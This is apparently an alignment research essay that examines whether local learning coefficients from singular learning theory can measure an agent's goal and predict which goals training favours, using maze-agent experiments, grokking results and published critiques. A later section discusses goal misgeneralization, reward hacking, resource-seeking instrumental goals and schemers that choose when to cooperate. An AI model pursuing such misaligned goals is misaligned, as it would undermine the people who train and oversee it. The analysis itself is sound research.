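The coefficients of the parts add up to 5.5, but the coefficient of the whole is 5, and subtracting the abilities' coefficient from it leaves 0 for the goal. The last column describes a network whose programmer wrote g = 1 into the code. This network behaves identically, but no weight stores the goal, so the goal's coefficient is 0.

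We can get the same zero without changing the network if we describe its weights by g and the ten products g × cᵢ instead of by g and the ten abilities. The ordinary LLC is still 5, because a smooth change of coordinates does not affect it. But if we vary g while holding the products fixed, the outputs never change, so g has a coefficient of 0. A weight-refined LLC depends on what stays fixed while the chosen weights vary, and that usually depends on how the programmer laid out the network.

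It is also hard to tell from the coefficient which goal the agent has, since it is 0.5 both for an agent that seeks the cheese and for one that avoids it. The goal of an agent that is indifferent to cheese, with g = 0, also has a coefficient of 0.5, but its abilities now have a coefficient of 0, because multiplying them by zero removes their effect on the outputs. The agent still has its ten skills, and changing g would put them to use, but the LLC reflects only the precision that the agent's present behavior requires. The measured complexity of an ability can therefore depend on the goal, which makes it hard to treat the abilities as a fixed quantity to subtract.

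Some real agents resemble the network with the built-in constant. Goal-conditioned policies, for example, receive a description of the goal as an input alongside the current situation. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) proposes that a good description should contain enough information for the agent to act optimally and leave out whatever is irrelevant to reaching the goal. The agent's weights hold the ability to pursue whichever goal it is given. An assistant that learns its task from a prompt is similar, at least with respect to that task, and a weight-refined LLC could not measure a goal that is in the prompt.

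### Finding which weights to vary

Even if a network stores its goal, researchers still have to find the weights that store it. This is difficult in the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied, because it represents the cheese's location redundantly. In small mazes, they marked a square by editing the network's cheese-tracking channels, then measured how readily the agent went straight to it. The average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and only 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

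Redundancy of this kind can hide a goal from a weight-refined LLC. Suppose a network has two goal numbers, both equal to 1, and uses whichever is larger. Lowering either alone has no effect, so each has a coefficient of 0. Together they have a coefficient of 0.5, because the larger must stay close to 1. A researcher who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

The agent's choice of target also depended on its surroundings. In about 5,000 mazes, Mini and colleagues examined the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Three measures of distance predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of them, the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps. If seeing the cheese nearby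 helps make the agent pursue it, some of the weights that select the target may also process what the agent sees.

Language models raise the same problem, but it is harder to study in them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a model that navigates a grid. Probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations, recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and its goal. When the model reasoned before moving, its representations shifted from these spatial cues towards the choice of the next action, so the information about the goal changed form during the task. The paper also notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

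Researchers could look for circuits instead of using whole layers, but they don't agree on what a circuit is. Some use the word for a set of the network's own units and connections, and others for a graph of features in a simpler model built to imitate the network. Only the first kind of circuit directly identifies weights that a sampler could vary. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that apparent circuits often have no single clear function and no clear boundary with the rest of the network.

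Researchers could also let the network's behavior determine the components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) describes attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for simple directions in weight space and tries to minimize how many the network needs for any one input. Unlike a data-refined LLC, this method does not require choosing a subset of the data first. The directions could be better candidates than layers, but researchers would still have to establish whether each one affects the objective or an ability that serves it.

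Retraining is a more direct test. Suppose an agent seeks red objects. Researchers could freeze everything except one candidate component and reward the agent for seeking green objects instead. If the agent switches quickly and navigates as well as before, the component can at least set the target. If its navigation gets worse, or it never switches, the component is the wrong one or is only one of several that set the target. This test would be worth doing before estimating any LLC, because otherwise the estimate has no clear connection to a goal.

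### Inputs on which the goals disagree

Restricting the data removes the need to locate the goal. An agent that seeks the corner and one that seeks the cheese act alike when the cheese is in the corner, so any effect of the goal on their behavior must appear on other levels. The obvious approach is to estimate the LLC on those levels, using the reward the designers intended.

This fails for the corner-seeking agent, which is the one we most want to understand. That agent is probably not at a minimum of the intended regret on those levels, and the local learning coefficient (LLC) is undefined away from a minimum.

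Measuring a successful agent raises a different problem if the chosen levels are too similar. Elliott and colleagues measured regret on levels where the cheese lay in a single direction, but they still sampled using regret on all levels. If they had sampled using regret on the chosen levels alone, the sampler would have settled on a degenerate policy that always moved in that direction, which is perfect on those levels but doesn't involve looking for cheese. The test inputs therefore have to be varied enough that only something like the goal in question produces the right actions.

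### Scoring a network against its own outputs

Bushnaq and colleagues offer a way around the missing minimum. Their behavioral loss compares a network with itself:

L_B(w) = the average over inputs x of ‖f_w(x) − f_w*(x)‖².

Here f_w* is the trained network and f_w is the same network with altered weights. The loss is zero at the trained weights and can't be negative, so the trained network is always at a minimum, even if it performs badly by the designers' standards. For language models, they suggest replacing the squared difference with a measure of the distance between probability distributions. They propose this loss for finding structure in networks, with the training data as inputs. Using it on inputs where two goals conflict extends their proposal, but the definition allows it.

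With the behavioral loss, the network is at a minimum on every input. The exact LLC therefore does not depend on how common each type of input is, and adding a new type can never lower it.

This suggests a more careful comparison. Suppose that the earlier agent, with ten abilities and a goal number g, has outputs that depend on g only on inputs where two goals disagree. On all other inputs, its outputs are the ability weights.

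| Inputs used | What the outputs determine | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Goals agree | ten abilities | 5 |
| Goals disagree | ten products g × cᵢ | 5 |
| Both | ten abilities and g | 5.5 |

Comparing the first two rows gives a difference of zero, even though g determines whether the agent approaches or flees. Comparing the first row with the last gives 0.5, because the inputs on which the goals agree already determine the abilities, and the remaining inputs add only g. The right comparison is therefore between the inputs on which the goals agree and all the inputs.

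The difference also includes everything else that the additional inputs require. Suppose the agent needs three more weights on those inputs, two for moving right and down and one for locating the cheese. The LLC on all inputs then rises to 7 and the difference to 2, but only a quarter of that difference concerns the goal. This happens because the behavioral loss measures all of the network's behavior on the chosen inputs, including its perception and planning.

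The LLC based on the behavioral loss even reflects habits that serve no purpose. A mouse that starts three cells below and three cells to the right of the corner has 20 shortest paths to it. All of them have the same regret, so weights that only determine which of these paths the mouse takes don't affect an LLC based on regret. They do affect the behavioral LLC, because changing the path changes the outputs. This is one reason why, as Bushnaq and colleagues show, the LLC for the behavioral loss is always at least as high as the LLC for the training loss on the same data.

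Using a maze with inner walls would remove some of the unwanted difference. On an open grid, an agent never has to move right or down to reach the top-left corner, so only the levels where the goals disagree require those moves. In a maze, it often has to go right or down to get around a wall. The levels with the cheese in the corner would therefore require all four moves, and the comparison would no longer count moving right and down as part of the goal. But it would still count the ability to find the cheese, which a corner-seeking agent doesn't need.

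The result would also depend on the size of the changes the sampler makes. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The exact LLC is 1/2, but at larger tolerances the quadratic term becomes negligible and the coefficient is about 1/4. With c = 0.1, this change happens at a tolerance of around 0.0001. (The paper puts the crossover at the fourth root of c, but the two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴.) A goal that only slightly shifts an agent's probabilities could be missed in the same way. They regard the choice of tolerance as an open problem, and suggest basing it on how much networks trained from different random starts differ.

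### Why the gridworld does not match abilities

We could compare two networks that differ only in their goals, instead of dividing up one network. The versions of the gridworld agent from before and after it began going to the cheese don't meet this condition, because the later version also has new skills. The corner is always in the same place while the cheese's location varies, so reaching them necessarily requires different levels of skill.

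Targets of the same kind are a better starting point. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach one of twelve objects, which combined three colours with four shapes. The mazes, rewards and length of training were the same for every object. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first. To test whether the choices were consistent, they scored each object for each agent and used the scores to predict choices between held-back pairs. They correctly predicted which object the agent reached first more often in 89.7% of cases, so it is reasonable to say these agents have stable preferences.

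They did not estimate LLCs, and their agents would need some changes to serve as a control. The objects were not equally easy to learn about: shape affected the agents' later preferences more than color did, crosses had the most influence and black had the least. Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random seed. And when an agent's training mazes contain a single object, it can succeed by going to anything that stands out. Reward then gives it no reason to distinguish a red cross from a blue ring, and the LLC on the training mazes need not include whatever makes it prefer one to the other. (Some of their agents did train with a second, unrewarded object present.)

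Objects can also differ in ways that researchers don't notice. In one maze from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the goal was a yellow diagonal line. Agents trained there later preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which looked like a preference for color over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that shrinking the picture for the agent made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different yellows. The researchers redrew the objects, simplified the maze and trained more than 1,000 agents.

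They measured ability and preference separately, as any matched comparison must. They measured ability by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which averaged 4 for trained agents and 96 for agents moving at random. They measured preference by the share of mazes in which the agent reached one object first. They treated 80% as a full preference because agents on their way to a visible object stepped on an invisible one in about 20% of mazes.

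Changing only the random seed could change which object an agent preferred. In mazes with a black background, agents trained to reach a yellow line split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a red line and a green one. We need groups of networks with the same training task and different targets, but the apparent difference in goals here is at least partly a difference in perception. Yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that the agents had learned to detect the line through one color channel or another. An agent that ignores the green line may not detect it. The agents that preferred red, unlike those that preferred green, also became somewhat less capable in the test mazes.

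### A control with matched abilities

A control experiment should force every agent to recognize both objects, and it should make the objects equivalent. One design would be:

1. Put a red square and a green square at random positions in every maze. Draw the walls, the floor and the mouse with equal amounts of red and green.
2. Reward half of the networks for reaching red and the other half for reaching green. Touching the wrong square ends the episode without a reward.
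3. Train at least 100 networks in each group from independent random starting weights.
4. Check each network's success rate, path length and preference in new mazes, and compare only networks with equal ability.
5. Estimate every LLC with the same sampler settings, at the same number of steps after the network has mastered the task.

Checking each network individually matters because some are unusual. Among 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. When the estimate is taken also matters, because the estimate for the gridworld agent kept falling long after its behavior had settled.

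We know the correct result of this control in advance, because swapping the red and green input weights of a red-seeking network turns it into a green-seeking one with exactly the same LLC. The two groups should have the same average LLC, and a clear difference between them would reveal a fault in the objects or the estimates. The control would also show how large a difference can arise when the goals are equally complex, though it can't show that one color is a simpler goal than the other.

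Switching the rewards after training would be the most informative test. Once a network reliably seeks red, researchers could start rewarding it for green. It already recognizes both squares and can navigate to either, so only its target has to change. If the estimated LLC rose by about 200 units, as it did in the gridworld, that would show that a change of target can cause a rise that large even when the new goal is no more complex than the old one. If the estimate hardly moved, the gridworld's rise would look more like a result of the new skills.

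The experiment should also compare the switched networks with networks that sought green from the start. Brown and Young found that agents trained on two goals in sequence continued to value features of the first, even when the second did not involve those features. A switched network may therefore keep traces of its old goal that add to its complexity.

It would make sense to compare goals of unequal complexity only after this control has worked. One group could seek red in every maze, while the other seeks red on dark floors and green on light ones. The floor's brightness could also determine whether the controls are reversed, so that both groups have to perceive it. Both groups would then need the same perception and navigation, and the second would need an additional rule for selecting its target. Following that rule counts as objective-related computation here because it determines which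 outcome the agent pursues, although one could also call it a skill.

The main practical obstacle is noise. The gridworld estimates had a standard deviation of about 85 across networks that all went to the cheese. With 100 networks in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be about 12, so the experiment could detect a difference of 25 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.5, which is what a single quadratic weight contributes, would require about 230,000 networks in each group. Starting both groups from the same initial weights might reduce the variation, but probably not by enough.

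### Might a goal cost only a few bits?

A more basic objection is that the choice between goals might not appear in the LLC at all. Picking one object out of twelve takes only 3.6 bits. Brown and Young's results make it plausible that preferences need little information. They predicted the preferences of agents with 4.8 million weights from how each agent had been trained, using just ten hidden variables per agent, and eight worked as well as ten. If each variable corresponded to one weight that acted quadratically, ten of them would add 5 to the LLC. (The variables summarize how the agents differ over one set of objects. They do not show how a network stores its preferences.)

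The toy agent shows the objection most clearly. Choosing between g = 1 and g = −1 takes one bit, but the LLC is the same for both. The LLC measures how precisely the weights must be set around a solution, not how much information it takes to pick that solution from a list.

One reply is that the LLC's contribution to the free energy grows with the number of examples, n. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* points out that the prior contributes only terms that do not grow with n, although these terms can still be important when n is small. The penalty for picking a goal from a list would be one of these terms. With a million examples, a difference of 0.5 in the LLC adds about 6.9 to the free energy, as much as picking one goal out of a thousand equally likely ones. With a trillion examples, it adds as much as picking one out of a million.

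This reply is correct if the two goals' LLCs differ. But if the goals use the same machinery and differ only in a label, the log n terms cancel and the comparison depends on the constant terms.

Whether the label contributes to the LLC depends on how the network stores it. Suppose the label is 50 bits long, the figure in Carlsmith's estimate. The network might store each bit as a switch, so that only the sign of a weight matters. If each weight is far enough from zero, small changes have no effect, and the 50 switches together have a coefficient of 0. The network might instead use 50 weights that each have to be close to a particular value.

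| How the network stores the label | LLC | Added free energy, a million examples | Added free energy, a trillion examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 switches | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| 50 precise weights | 25 | 345 | 691 |

(The first row assumes that each switch was equally likely to be on or off before training. The second leaves out fixed costs.)

A coefficient near zero for a goal could therefore mean either that the network holds almost no information about the goal or that it holds this information in a robust form. An estimate of the LLC alone can't distinguish these cases. Carlsmith's figure of 50 parameters doesn't distinguish them either, so it leaves open whether the advantage of a simpler goal grows with the amount of training data or stays the same.

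## Does training favor the goal with the lower coefficient?

The LLC alone determines which of two solutions a Bayesian learner favors only when both have the same loss or regret. If the solution with the lower LLC performs worse, then according to the free energy formula the learner favors it up to a certain amount of data and favors the better-performing one after that. Gradient descent sometimes behaves similarly, but nobody has derived when it should. In several experiments, the result also depended on things the formula leaves out, such as the starting weights and the order of the training tasks.

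### The critical sample size

Suppose policy 1 is simpler and policy 2 has lower regret. Let δλ be the difference between their LLCs and δG the difference between their regrets, both positive. Leaving out smaller terms, the difference between their free energies is

F₁ − F₂ = n δG − δλ log n.

A Bayesian learner prefers policy 1 while this is negative. The preference switches when

n / log n = δλ / δG.

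In the gridworld, the mean LLC estimates were 126.2 for agents that head for the corner (phase 2) and 328.7 for agents that go to the cheese (phase 3), a difference of 202.5. Given this difference, the switching point depends on the regret gap.

| Regret gap | n / log n at the switch | Critical n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 547 | about 4,600 |
| 0.1 | 2,025 | about 20,000 |
| 0.01 | 20,250 | about 250,000 |

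The first gap is the regret of a perfect phase 2 agent when α is 0.6, and the other two are assumed for illustration. The gap is small when the cheese is rarely away from the corner. When α is 1%, the gap in the open grid is about 0.006 and the critical n is about 420,000. When α is 0, there is no gap, and the simpler policy is still favored however much data there is.

These figures illustrate the formula but are not forecasts. The LLC estimates come from sampling with nβ = 1,000, which allows much more excess regret than a learner with 20,000 trajectories would.

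### Why n is not a count of training steps

In the formula, n is the number of trajectories a Bayesian learner has taken into account. An agent trained with B trajectories per step has seen B × S of them after S steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses B × S as the counterpart of n when comparing the agent's training with Bayesian learning, but leaves the exact relationship between the two as an open problem.

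Training can take longer to switch goals than the formula predicts. In one published run with α at 0.6, the agent was still heading for the corner at step 2,000. Even with only three trajectories per step, it would have seen 6,000 by then, more than the 4,600 at which the formula predicts the switch. A Bayesian learner considers every setting of the weights at each n, whereas gradient descent takes small steps from its current weights, so its progress also depends on the learning rate.

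The critical n also depends on the units of reward. If the cheese were worth 10 instead of 1, the task and the exact LLCs would stay the same, but every regret would be ten times larger. A gap of 0.1 would become 1, and the critical n would fall from about 20,000 to about 1,500.

### The argument that a simpler goal can screen off the intended one

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues from this trade-off that a perfect specification is not enough for alignment. Its example is training data that amount to a detailed constitution, thousands of pages long, which only the intended behavior fully satisfies. A shortcut that satisfies most of it could need far less precise weights. With finite data, training might find the shortcut and perhaps stay there. Compressing a trained model to run on a phone could make this worse, because compression trades some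 performance for lower complexity.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* applies the argument to agents. Safety guarantees often assume that training gets close to an optimal policy, which is safe. Suppose any policy within 0.001 of the optimal return is safe. Training can still favor a misaligned policy with slightly more regret than that if its LLC is lower by more than 0.001 × n / log n, where n is the number of trajectories. The required difference is about 72 for a million trajectories and about 36 million for a trillion. The argument is therefore much stronger for mistakes that barely reduce reward than for those that reduce it noticeably.

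The paper suggests three applications:

- **Goal misgeneralization.** An agent may pursue a simpler goal than the intended one because the two earn similar rewards in training.
- **Reward hacking.** A reward model may settle on a simple pattern, such as a preference for long answers or lists. Training an assistant with it would then amplify the bias and add a simplicity bias of its own.
- **Instrumental goals.** An agent trained in many environments could learn a separate strategy for each, or it could learn to acquire resources everywhere. The second policy might have more regret but be simpler to represent.

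The coin game fits the first of these only loosely, because its two rules score equally well on the training levels and there is no critical n. Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide a better example. They trained some agents with a few levels where the cheese was outside the corner, and those levels penalized going to the corner.

All three applications assume that the misaligned solution has the lower LLC, but nobody has measured whether it does in systems of this kind. If the misaligned solution is more complex, the same inequality favors the intended behavior. This might be true of a schemer, which has to work out when to cooperate.

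### What the gridworld supports

The gridworld agents moved from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, as the theory predicted. An agent stopped at step 2,000 would have gone to the corner when its designers wanted it to seek the cheese. But this doesn't show that a preference for simplicity was holding the agent back, because it may just take longer to learn more skills. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reviews another possible explanation, from research on networks without nonlinear steps. In such networks, gradient descent can linger near a series of saddle points, where the loss landscape is level but some direction still leads down. This also produces long plateaus and sudden drops.

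Some of the gridworld agents skipped phase 2. A Bayesian learner also skips a phase that offers too little improvement for its complexity, so the skipping alone is not evidence against the theory. Raising α or the discount factor reduces phase 2's share of the total improvement, and the skipping occurred at high values of both, so the direction of the effect matches the theory.

The Bayesian account explains phase 2 less well. It predicts that a learner would go straight from phase 1 to phase 3, but 23 of the 25 networks passed through phase 2. With α at 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, the rules of the task imply a regret of about 0.51 in phase 1, 0.37 in phase 2 and zero in phase 3 (ignoring the time limit). The move from phase 1 to phase 2 therefore brings 27% of the total improvement but 33% of the total rise in the mean LLC estimates. With these numbers, phase 2 overtakes phase 1 when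 n / log n is about 700, but phase 3 overtakes phase 2 earlier, at about 547.

Errors in the estimates could explain the discrepancy, which would disappear if the mean for phase 2 were below 110 instead of 126. As published, however, the figures support the order of the phases but don't predict which phases occur.

### From Bayesian learners to gradient descent

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of learning in a network small enough for them to derive some LLCs exactly. The network compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. The weights for the inputs form regular polygons when plotted in the plane. A pentagon, which leaves out one input, has a lower LLC than a hexagon (7 versus 8.5) but a higher loss (0.069 versus 0.048). As n increased, the posterior jumped between polygons as the formula predicted. Gradient descent also moved from solutions with high loss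 and low LLC to ones with low loss and high LLC.

Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is that each sudden change in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition behind it. The hypothesis covers which solutions replace which, but not how many training steps this takes.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a similar result from Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the input. The networks first approached a simpler, general solution with a lower estimated LLC, but further training moved them away from it to a memorizing solution with a higher LLC.

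In grokking, by contrast, gradient descent can end up at the solution with the lower LLC when two solutions fit the training data about equally well. A network that groks first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports this for small networks that learned addition modulo 53, with results averaged over 100 random seeds. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on the training data stayed almost constant and accuracy on new data rose sharply.

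But the networks learned the more complex solution first and kept it for a long time. Their training set never grew, so a change in n cannot explain why they eventually moved away from it. The paper therefore separates which solution is statistically preferred from when training reaches it, and leaves the second question to the dynamics of optimization. Stopping training once the training loss was near zero would have produced the solution with the higher LLC.

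The paper's exact formulas do not settle the comparison either. For the network in this experiment, they give at most about 27,000 for memorizing and about 81,000 for a typical late solution, which is the opposite order from the estimates. The two figures are not comparable, because only the output layer's weights vary in the first. The late solution's LLC would also be lower if the solution used fewer distinct units than the network has. The evidence that the LLC falls therefore comes from the estimates.

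Starting weights are a bigger problem for the Bayesian account. They largely determined which direction stood out in the gridworld agents, and they influenced which rule the bracket classifiers learned, but a Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on them. We could treat each trained network as one random draw from the posterior, but then both rules would appear often only if their free energies were nearly equal. With 200,000 examples and equal losses, a 70:30 split between two rules corresponds to an LLC difference of only 0.07. A difference of 1 would make the rule with the lower LLC 200,000 times as likely as the other. So either the two rules have nearly equal free energies, or gradient descent does not sample from the posterior.

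### Constant terms and the critics

The critical n also leaves out terms in the free energy that don't grow with n, including the prior's contribution. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* notes that changing the prior can delay a transition or remove it. The gridworld network has about 200,000 weights, so a difference of 0.005 per weight in these terms would add up to 1,000. With a regret gap of 0.1, that would raise the critical n from 20,000 to about 31,000 if the difference favored the simpler policy, or lower it to about 8,300 if it favored the complex one.

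This is close to Skalse's main objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He argues that what a network tends to learn depends on the prior over its weights and on how its architecture maps weights to functions, and that the theory abstracts away from both. He also thinks results about unlimited data matter little, because older theories already explain why models generalize when data are plentiful. In his own account, simple functions occupy far more of a neural network's weight space than complex ones, and training resembles drawing at random from all the weight settings that fit the data. The overall volume of a region matters in that account, but it affects only the constant terms in the free energy formula.

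Skalse does not object to treating gradient descent as Bayesian learning, since he considers the two quite similar in practice. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of many of the papers on LLCs, replied that he probably sees a larger gap between them than Skalse does. Murfet also agreed that the theory does not explain why neural networks in particular generalize well. He considers the formula's usefulness at realistic sample sizes an empirical question, and pointed to its success at fairly small n in the polygon network. Both expect the theory to help explain sudden changes during training. *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* suggests stating early on how what people want to know differs from what the theory currently addresses.

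A separate criticism applies even to a true Bayesian learner. Dmitry Vaintrob argues in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that the formula may need far more data than real networks see, and that in the worst case the amount needed grows exponentially with the number of weights. The formula also relies on exact degeneracies, which small imperfections destroy, just as a tiny quadratic term changed the exact LLC of w⁴ in Bushnaq and colleagues' example. Such a change might have no effect on a learner with a realistic amount of data.

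Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the formula fails. In one analysis of modular addition, the free energy depends mainly on how the weights of many neurons are distributed, rather than on the neighborhood of any single solution. The other case is a large weight matrix written as a product of two smaller ones. In real networks, the strengths of the matrix's components decline gradually, so there is no clear cutoff below which they can be treated as zero. He still values the measurements made with LLC estimators, but he objects to using the formula for unlimited data to predict what a learner will favor, as the critical n calculation does.

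### Free energy ranks whole solutions

Even if training followed the formula exactly, we could not predict which goal it would favor from refined LLCs for the weights or data that concern each goal. Suppose two networks have the same training loss and n is a million.

| | Goal weights only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.5 | 12 |
| Network B | 2 | 10 |

Network A has the simpler goal by this measure, but a Bayesian learner favors B by about a trillion to one, because the free energy depends on the whole network's LLC, not the goal's coefficient. A's goal might, for example, require more complex perception or planning, which would raise the whole network's LLC.

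A data-refined LLC has a different limitation. If we estimate it on levels where two goals disagree, and training did not include those levels, the estimate does not enter the free energy for that training. It may help us understand how the network works, but training did not penalize that complexity. Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment avoided both problems by using whole networks and the retraining data.

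A refined LLC could help predict which goal training favors if the two networks were otherwise equal and the goal's contribution simply added to the rest. The control experiment with red and green squares is meant to approximate these conditions.

### An account based on salient features

Brown and Young do not measure complexity to explain what agents come to pursue. They compared 108 agents, each trained to reach either one object or two in succession, and then predicted the preferences of a group of 298 agents from that group's training histories. In their account, some features of an object are more salient than others, meaning that agents learn to value them faster.

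Their model simulates training with a few hidden variables. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises its total value to roughly a fixed level. The most salient features receive most of the increase. If the shape is twice as salient as the color, it receives four times as much of each increase, because salience affects both how much a hidden variable changes and how much that variable counts toward the total value.

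| Training | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Blue cross, then red cross | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

After the first stage, a blue cross is already worth 4, so the agent has little left to learn in the second stage. The agent in the second row still prefers red to blue, although it trained on blue most recently. Brown and Young observed this pattern in their agents. When two training goals shared a feature, the agents valued the new feature much less than they otherwise would have, and reversing the order of the goals could change the agents' final preferences considerably.

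The two accounts may be compatible on the first stage. When a maze contains only a red cross, going to crosses and going to red things earn the same reward, so something other than reward must determine which goal the agent learns. Shape might be salient because a policy that follows it has a lower LLC. Brown and Young relate salience to earlier findings that networks exploit easily learned shortcuts. Their model derives salience from the agents' behavior and does not explain what makes a feature salient.

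The agents' preferences depended on which object came first in training. This doesn't match a Bayesian learner that kept all its data, which would reach the same conclusion in either order, or one that discarded the data from the first stage, which would show no trace of it. But a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as the full version, so order explains a fairly small part of the variation. The evidence is also limited to one architecture and one training algorithm.

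Researchers could test whether salience reflects complexity by training some agents to follow shape and others to follow color, then training both groups further in mazes that contain only red crosses. If both groups earned the same reward and the agents that followed shape had consistently lower LLCs for the whole network, simplicity could explain the salience of shape. If the agents that followed shape had equal or higher LLCs, the preference for shape would have to come from something else, such as the architecture or the way gradient descent searches.
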